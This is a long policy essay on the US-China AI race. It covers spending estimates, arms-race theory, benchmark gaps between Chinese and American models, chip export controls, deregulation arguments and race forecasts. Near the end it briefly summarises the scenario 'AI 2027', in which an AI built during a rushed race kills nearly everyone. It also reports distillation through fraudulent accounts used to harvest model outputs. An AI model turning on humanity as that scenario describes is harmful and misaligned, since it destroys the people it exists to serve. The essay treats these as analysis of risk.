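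For basic research, Acharya and Arnold examined grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation. About 3 per cent of the money went to grants whose descriptions contained AI terms, and the foundation's own categories gave between 1 and 3 per cent. For applied work, they reviewed 594 projects in the government's calls for proposals. Only 22 explicitly concerned AI or its methods, and these made up 3 per cent of the total value. A broader count that included robots and anything "smart" found 85 projects, worth 13 per cent of the total. They lowered that share to 10 per cent because much of the money probably went on hardware.

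The estimate of military spending on AI research was mostly guesswork. The ministry left 309 billion yuan of its science spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They also assumed that 60 per cent of it went to research and development, and that at most a tenth of that concerned AI.

| | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
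|---|---|---|
| Target for core AI industry, 2020 | 150 | 22 |
| Target for core AI industry, 2025 | 400 | 58 |
| Target for core AI industry, 2030 | 1,000 | 145 |
| Civilian public AI research, 2018 | 12–39 | 1.7–5.7 |
| Military AI research, 2018 | at most 19 | at most 2.7 |

They intended the separate estimates only as steps towards a total of the right order of magnitude, which they put at a few billion dollars. Even the two upper limits add up to $8.4 billion, about an eighteenth of the $150 billion target for 2030. The worst mistake was to treat that target as annual spending. Spreading it over the years from 2018 to 2030 gives about $11.5 billion a year, which is still too high, but by less.

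An estimate built on so many assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but is much less likely to be wrong by a factor of five. To spend even $20 billion a year on AI research, the government would have had to give AI more than a fifth of all its civilian and military research money, yet only one project in seven involved AI by the looser test. According to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*, a speaker at a US Air Force event had put China's AI spending at $12 billion and expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020. If she meant government research, $70 billion was more than the ministry reported spending on all civilian research in 2018.

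The higher figures were believable partly because Chinese cities and provinces had announced large AI funds. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) warned that nobody could tell how much of the announced money was being spent, who was providing it or what it bought. State-backed investment funds may also have put a few billion dollars a year into AI companies, but Acharya and Arnold do not count this as research and think the reported sums are overstated.

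They also found that Chinese public spending in 2018 was of the same order as what Washington planned for 2020. That finding did not settle how the two countries' military spending on AI compared. CSET researchers later examined more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts and suggested that China's armed forces might be spending as much on AI as America's, or more, the South China Morning Post reported. Both findings can be true, because a country can match its rival's military spending on AI without spending tens of billions on research.

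### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Schmidt chaired it, and Work, who had started Project Maven, was his deputy. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that America was not prepared to compete. The next month, members of the commission described the American lead as slim and rapidly shrinking (Hudson 2021, *NSCAI Commissioners on the Importance of AI*).

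The commissioners recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year, from about $1 billion to $32 billion in 2026. That target was nearly four times the highest total that Acharya and Arnold's figures allow for China's civilian and military spending in 2018. A comparison of government budgets did not support the recommendation, but it was not necessarily excessive, because Chinese spending might have grown a great deal by 2026 and research can be worth paying for whatever a rival does. The commissioners also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips, which Washington later pursued through export controls.

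The commissioners called for speed, but their report of more than 700 pages also has a chapter on the dangers of autonomous weapons. They expected Russia and China to test military AI less thoroughly than the United States would, and proposed that Washington work with allies on international standards for testing it.

### Whether it was an arms race

People who wanted to prevent an "AI arms race" did much to popularize the phrase. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. By 2020 Will Roper, who oversaw weapons buying for the US Air Force, used similar words to urge the Pentagon to move faster.

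Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, tested the phrase "AI arms race" against a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Under that definition, two or more countries are in an arms race when they are roughly comparable in strength, their defence policies depend heavily on each other, and their military spending rises abnormally fast at the same time. They must also be raising spending because of each other, not for domestic reasons. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal. In an arms race, growth is above 10 per cent and may reach 25.

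The United States and China arguably meet the conditions for an arms race about strength and rivalry, but Scharre thinks they don't meet the one about spending. An independent estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in the 2020 budget year, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He gives no figure for China, but Acharya and Arnold's upper estimate of $2.7 billion also supports his view.

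His conclusion is reasonable, but the test could hardly have given a different result. AI's share of the budget is a level of spending, while Wallace's definition concerns how fast military spending grows. To raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent, the Pentagon would have to spend an extra $35 billion, which would mean increasing its AI research from $5 billion to $40 billion in a single year. Two countries could double their military AI spending every year for two years, each out of fear of the other, without coming near the threshold. Wallace's test also fits poorly with Scharre's own example of a classic race, between the United States and the Soviet Union. By Jennings's figures, neither side's spending grew by as much as 10 per cent a year over the Cold War as a whole, though it did in some periods.

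Scharre's stronger objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed reject the term "arms race" for the same reason, but accept that a wider competition in AI could include an arms race in military uses. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, adds that rivals could once count each other's battleships and missiles, but anyone can now pick an AI statistic that suits their story. He thinks talk of an arms race is mostly a way to press for more spending.

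The difference affects whether a false alarm can start a race. Better AI, like the computer research of the 1980s, is useful whatever a rival does, so correcting a government's estimate of its rival would not stop it investing, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fear could still change how much it invests, how much it hides and how many precautions it skips.

A general technology can also matter more than a weapon in the long run. Scharre notes that in 1790 China did about a third of the world's manufacturing and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after industrialisation, Europe's share was 62 per cent and China's was 6 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than four-fifths of the world's land. Chinese leaders who know this history have reason not to miss another such change, whether or not an American programme worries them.

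Scharre prefers to describe the military side of the AI race as a security dilemma. If one country automates its forces to react faster, the other is less safe and may automate too, until people in both countries have less control over a war. He cites the First World War, when Germany became interested in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both sides ended up with a weapon that increased suffering and gave neither a significant advantage.

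Scharre also worries about armed forces that rush to be first. While developing the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the US military carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow problem because the program was behind schedule. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre therefore advises governments to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, since rivals who believe the claim may cut their own testing. He has no example of a country cutting tests of military AI for that reason. In the model of racing AI teams, competition creates the same danger.

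### What Americans did with the message

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested how Americans react to different ways of talking about the race. YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018. All respondents read that leading analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning. One group read nothing more, and the others each read one of three short messages.

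The first message said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted the leaked memo about a Chinese Manhattan Project. The second warned that a race could lead to accidents and catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of the world. Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One favoured investing more in military AI even if that risked worsening the race, and the other favoured working hard to cooperate with China even if the United States lost some advantages. The table adds up the answers published in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

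| Message | People | Agree on more military AI | Disagree | Agree on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war message had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. The figure is the fall in the average answer, from about 0.61 to about 0.44 on a scale from 2 (strong agreement) to −2 (strong disagreement). The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, which could be chance in groups of this size, and the share who disagreed rose by six.

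The message about staying ahead of China did not increase support for military AI. The experiment cannot show that alarm about a rival has little effect on public opinion, because even the first group had just read that a race was beginning. Testing the effect of that claim would require a group that had not heard it. A single paragraph in a survey is also much weaker than years of speeches and headlines.

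Respondents' support for arming against China was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with it, so most apparently did not think that the first would make the second harder. In a separate question about AI research, 46 per cent rated the United States above average or best in the world, and 53 per cent said the same of China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* compares these ratings with a 2018 study by Jeffrey Ding of Oxford, who put China's AI capability at about half of America's. The GovAI paper warns that exaggerating China's capability could worsen tensions.

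### The "AI gap" and the missile gap

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022 that some of the warnings in Washington about an "AI gap" repeated the mistake of earlier false alarms about a German atomic bomb and a missile gap. The United States and its allies still dominated the supply of advanced chips and the most influential AI research, and more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there after graduating. Belfield and Ruhl also thought false alarms were more likely with software than with ordinary weapons because software is harder to verify.

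Belfield and Ruhl's evidence shows that the United States was ahead in 2022, which most of those raising the alarm accepted. The commissioners had said so the year before. The bomber gap, too, was a mistake about future production, not about who was ahead at the time. To show that the AI gap was the same mistake, Belfield and Ruhl would have needed evidence about how fast China was likely to improve. They still called the threat from an aggressive Chinese Communist Party very real, and argued for better intelligence and calmer judgement about it.

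The alarm about China had a stronger basis than the earlier alarm about Japan. In a 2020 essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison argued that AI was an existential priority for the Chinese Communist Party and that China might overtake the United States in applying it within ten years. Schmidt was also chairing the commission, so he had a part in both the official inquiry and one of the most prominent warnings. But the ambition the essay described was public Chinese policy, and Acharya and Arnold, who had revised the spending figures downward, also accepted that China had this ambition.

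China was also a different kind of rival from the Soviet Union. CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, noted that the United States had not faced a competitor with a larger economy since about 1885, but that China's economy, adjusted for local prices, had passed America's in 2014. The Chinese target for 2030 was little more than 1 per cent of China's 2017 economic output, so its size alone was no reason to disbelieve it.

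## How far behind China is, and whether it is racing towards AGI

How good Chinese AI is and what the Chinese government wants from it are separate questions. Anyone can partly judge the quality, because Chinese companies publish most of their best models. It is much harder to find out whether the government is trying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. American analysts in the 1950s confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it intended to build when they forecast its bomber numbers from the floor space of its factories.

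### The DeepSeek shock

By the measure of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. The first Chinese model to outscore OpenAI's GPT-4 came in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The delay was shorter for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a rival called R1 and claimed to have trained it for $6 million.

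The investor Marc Andreessen called this AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion.

Investors had underestimated how quickly a Chinese company could follow. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), give part of the explanation in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. OpenAI kept its method secret, but the release of o1 proved that such a method worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort.

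The reaction to R1 then went too far. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 of mid-2026. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration. Still, almost two years after R1, 80,000 Hours put the best Chinese models about six months behind.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that many Americans are still shaken by DeepSeek and suspect that China has some advantage that test scores miss, such as electricity or talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. Several prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

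### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It measures China's lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model and finding the last day when the best American model was at most one point better. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5, released in August 2025, but more than a point below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind on its first day, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better Chinese model appeared.

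By this method Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four months to 14. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of only four months, but this time it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The two comparisons largely measure the same gap, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Most of the apparent improvement comes from a looser rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the uncertain scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it required a higher score outright, the lag was six months.

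British and American government tests have pointed in opposite directions on whether China is catching up. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated from cyber tasks that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 its estimate had been six to ten months, NDTV reported. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had evaluated a DeepSeek model, and readers discussed the result online under the heading *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*.

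Financial analysts and newspapers often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The newest figures look worse for China. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and thinks the gap could reach nine months. On Artificial Analysis's widely used index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

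| Date | What the testers compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter rule |
| May 2026 | A DeepSeek model and American models, in US government tests | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | 6% |
| July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
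| October 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Top Chinese and American models, on the Artificial Analysis index | 47 points against 65 |

### Why the measures disagree

The percentage gap between two models shrinks when a test is too easy. If an American model scores 97 out of 100 and a Chinese one scores 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, yet the Chinese model fails twice as often. On a harder test the same two models might score 65 and 47. Bloomberg Businessweek had this problem when it asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that most of the sites worked perfectly. The test therefore distinguished the models mainly by price. China's Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. The Chinese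 price advantage is real, but it doesn't show which model could do harder work.

Companies also choose and prepare for their tests. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results in which the model beat Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, on 30 of 35 tests, and Fable 5 on 12 of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 warns against taking those results at face value. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind, which makes their models look more broadly capable than they are. American companies do this too, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions the companies have not seen.

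That may be why the American government's figure was among the highest. But outsiders can't easily check private tests. One reader of the CAISI evaluation said a less charitable summary would be that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. The same reader would not have been surprised if Chinese testers had reached the opposite conclusion.

The gap also depends on the task. Chinese models come closest to American ones in writing software, the area where Chinese companies have copied most. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.8 in working through long tasks on its own. According to Interconnects, its successor, GLM-5.3, is probably still good at a narrower range of tasks than the American flagships.

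Finally, every estimate of the gap in months depends on release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month figure, though this adjustment is a personal estimate.

A lag of seven to nine months makes a large difference in capability. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long as the best models can, and one nine months behind about a fifth as long.

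### Chips and borrowed progress

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk builds on this estimate. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

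On past trends, a 16-to-one advantage in chips should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, it adds a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half their chips would then lose about three months of their lead.

The measured lag is only about half of 13 months. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, training one model on the answers of another, which it estimates shortens China's lag by 6.5 months. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. There is little evidence for the size of distillation's effect, and much of it comes from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1.

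ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies also gain from following because they can buy the same training data months later at a fraction of the price and hear which techniques have worked. If these gains are worth more than 6.5 months, and the true lag is nine months counting unreleased models, Chinese companies would be more than 15 months behind without them. That is more than the computing estimate predicts, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

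Still, all the estimates imply that American progress speeds up Chinese progress. This complicates the fifth question, whether the rival would have done the same anyway. In the missile race, the Soviet Union could respond only if its leaders decided to. But faster American progress would give Chinese laboratories more to copy, and so speed them up, even if nobody in Beijing felt threatened.

China's lag may now grow. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But Anthropic expects copiers to find ways round this, and they can still see the finished code a model writes. Chinese chips are catching up with Western ones in their specifications, but according to Epoch AI their software is so unreliable that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for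 at least the next few years.

### Whether Beijing is racing

A lag of six or nine months does not show that the Chinese government is trying to close it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to AGI between the United States and China is largely a Western fiction. In a passage quoted by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. However, he doubts that China is acting on that belief.

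Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They warn that an American sprint to build it could provoke such a race.

The best evidence that China is racing towards AGI comes from its companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named AGI as his goal. But American executives speak the same way, and a company's goal doesn't show that its government shares it.

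The government's own record is more mixed. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, told officials to attach importance to AGI and to guard against its risks, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. The AI Plus policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is mainly about using AI throughout industry, science and public services. The State Council wants more than 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Party's proposals for the five-year plan for 2026–2030 call for carrying out AI Plus in full.

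Spending is weaker evidence. China launched a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. The fund is large, but its total, to be spent over several years, is close to the upper end of Acharya and Arnold's figures for Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 alone.

A government racing towards AGI would probably also concentrate its chips and researchers in one or two laboratories, but Gul describes dozens of competing Chinese companies. Such a government would be unlikely to let companies give away their best models if it hoped to win a decisive lead with them. These are reasonable signs that no crash programme existed by late 2026, but China may be held back by a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition, much as a poor first missile held back the Soviet ICBM force before 1962.

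Arbel and Tokson argue, without examining Beijing's aims, that the race is unreal because nobody could win it. They say the competition has no finish line and that, because ideas leak, whoever speeds up also speeds up its rivals. The evidence on distillation supports the point about leaks. They concede that a lead might last if AI could improve itself fast enough for the leader's advantage to compound, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this.

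The two governments' incentives to race depend on who is right about self-improvement, and on what each government believes about it. Under what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, even a small lead would grow until the leader could disarm everyone else. A government that believes this is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassuring news about China would not make it stop racing. If Arbel and Tokson are right, leading alone is worth much less, so restraint is possible and a false belief about the rival can do damage. They add that talk of a race may create a security dilemma and so start one.

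### What American officials have said

In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies judged, in their annual public threat assessment, that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The State Council had announced much the same goal in 2017. The agencies' judgement is about what China wants, not how likely it is to succeed. Pursuing this goal also need not mean racing to AGI, since a country could become the most influential AI power by spreading cheap and useful models.

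David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. His figure is close to independent estimates, unlike the missile gap figures, which were badly wrong. But his conclusion is doubtful, because every month counts only if a lead of a few months can become permanent, which Arbel and Tokson deny.

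Vice President Vance warned of a worst case in which America pauses to deal with safety and its people find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in 2024 and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. This was a recommendation for US policy, not an estimate of what China will do.

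None of these statements includes a numerical forecast of China's progress. The old National Intelligence Estimates forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, so critics could later check them against photographs. Critics can't do that with a claim that every month counts.

### Unreleased models and hidden aims

Tests of published models can partly reveal China's AI capabilities, much as the Corona satellites revealed the size of the Soviet missile force in 1961. Satellite photographs of data centres also help analysts estimate computing power, but they do not show what models are being trained inside. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

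Unreleased models are probably a bigger problem for Beijing than for Washington, because American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. A Chinese analyst who tests only released models will underestimate the American lead. One who allows for unreleased models has to guess how much stronger they are, and a cautious analyst will guess high. Soviet planners had less of this problem, because the United States announced most of its missile programmes.

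China's aims are even harder to observe. The equivalent of the documents Penkovsky copied would be papers recording how much Chinese leaders decided to spend on AGI and why. Until such papers appear, analysts can watch for changes in behaviour, such as companies that stop publishing their best models or a sudden transfer of chips to one laboratory. Neither would be conclusive. For example, a company may stop publishing its models to make money, as American companies did.

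In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but the Soviet case suggests that a government that is behind has good reasons to hide it.

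Inspection would help, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, think an AI treaty would be much harder to verify than a nuclear weapons treaty. Civilian and military AI systems are often nearly identical, so inspectors would need to see each country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart.

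## Whether race forecasts have changed American and Chinese policy since 2022

American officials have acted on their beliefs about Chinese AI without being able to inspect it. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a licence. In the announcement, one official said that China wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030 and accused it of using its computing power to modernise its armed forces and monitor its citizens. China's State Council had published the 2030 goal in a 2017 plan, and it was now part of the official American case for the restrictions.

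Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in chips and said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The chip controls gave Beijing a more direct grievance than the Minuteman buildup had given Moscow, because they were meant to hold China back, while the missile program did not interfere with Soviet factories.

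The American chip export controls of October 2022 came seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and well before the best-known forecasts of a race to AGI. American officials imposed them out of fear of Chinese military power and of an ambition that Beijing had announced.

### How China answered the chip controls

Washington tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. The table lists Chinese measures that may have been responses to American policy, with the evidence for each link.

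| Chinese measure | Date | Reason given | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rules for generative AI, lighter than the draft | July 2023 | Balancing development and security | Inferred from the changes to the draft |
| Third national chip fund, 344 billion yuan | May 2024 | Building up the chip industry | Inferred from its size and timing |
| Ban on selling the United States gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | December 2024 | National security | Announced the day after new American controls |
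| Warnings to AI leaders not to visit the United States | Early 2025 | Risk of leaks or arrest | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| Xi's call to master advanced chips and basic software | April 2025 | Self-reliance | Inferred from the subject |

The ban on metals was clearly a countermeasure. It followed the American controls within a day, and Beijing suspended it a year later as part of a trade truce. Chinese officials had also publicly complained about American policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) quotes Ambassador Zhang Jun, who at the UN Security Council in July 2023 accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing other countries' development.

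It is harder to attribute China's drive to make its own chips to the controls. The government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019, with about 204 billion, or about one and a half times as much. The third, set up after 2022, was about 1.7 times the size of the second. This slightly faster growth is only weak evidence that the controls increased spending. The 2019 fund had also followed American sanctions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, so it does not show what Beijing would have done without American pressure.

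In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. If Beijing had wanted only to regain access to American chips, it would have welcomed the sales. But it had reason to doubt that they would last, and it now had domestic chipmakers to protect. China kept favouring domestic chips after Washington eased the limits, much as the Minuteman programme continued after the alarm that had helped to start it had passed.

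Officials and commentators in both countries now expect controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators agreed in July 2026 that more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. President Trump said much the same in November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

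The Wall Street Journal, which broke the news of the travel warnings, reported that the authorities feared AI experts might reveal secrets or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent, since Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at America's request. Beijing published no order, so the evidence for these motives comes from unnamed sources. If they were right, the warnings are a small example of a spiral, in which an arrest requested by America made China more secretive and Chinese secrecy makes American analysts more suspicious.

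### China as an argument against regulation

In January 2025 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety, whose requirements he called a threat to "American technological leadership", and asked for a plan to keep America dominant in AI. In July the White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, which compared AI to the space race and recommended removing rules that slowed companies down, speeding up permits for data centres and enforcing the chip controls more strictly.

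Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Companies made the same case when the administration asked for advice on its plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's lead. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models.

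These companies had commercial reasons to want fewer rules, and the argument that restricting American companies helps Chinese ones is older than the current alarm about AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing on privacy included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The companies' advice also cannot have been the source of the administration's policy, because Trump had cancelled the safety order before they sent it.

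Believing in a race with China does not automatically lead to deregulation. Biden also thought that America, not China, had to lead in AI, and said so in his farewell address in the same passage that called for safeguards. His administration had required companies to report safety tests of their largest models. Biden and Trump drew opposite conclusions from much the same view of China, so the difference must have come largely from what each already thought about regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which its supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

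Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if a lead lasts, if regulation slows companies down and if racing without rules makes the country safer. To show that leads don't last, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps are a poor guide, but a lag of six to nine months supports his conclusion almost as well. His evidence on whether regulation slows companies is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and there may be no equivalent for AI models of a rule that produced better cars.

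Abiri finds a similar but less visible pattern in Beijing. The draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before launching any product. The final version dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks lenient rules could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Her account of the effect is plausible, but it does not prove Beijing's motive, since a government might relax unworkable rules to help its own economy. Abiri notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive drafts.

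### The Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commissioners had given no evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build it.

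The proposal did not become policy. The following month, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet significantly affected American military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a sprint to superintelligence. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up scientific research using AI and government computers. American companies kept building the leading models for their own reasons and mostly with their own money.

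### Two forecasts and their readers

*Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was one of the two forecasts that did most to spread the idea of a race to AGI. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected the American government to take charge of its development soon afterwards. He wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and he urged AI companies to protect their research from Chinese spies.

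In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how such a race might go. In the story, China steals the best American model and gathers its own researchers into one national project. American leaders then have to choose between slowing down to make their AI safe and pressing on to stay ahead. In the version where they press on, the AI kills nearly everyone.

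Aschenbrenner wanted America to win the race, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted to warn people about it, but their forecasts could have the same effect on a reader who already saw China as the main danger. Vice President Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance gave the answer quoted in the previous section, about Americans ending up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

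But *AI 2027* probably did not give Vance that view. In February, two months before it appeared, he had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and warned about authoritarian governments using AI to strengthen their armed forces. The evidence that *Situational Awareness* influenced policy is stronger, because the Manhattan Project proposal came five months after it and closely resembled it. Ivanka Trump had recommended it to her followers in September 2024. However, the commissioners did not credit Aschenbrenner in their recommendation, and people in Washington had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project since at least 2018.

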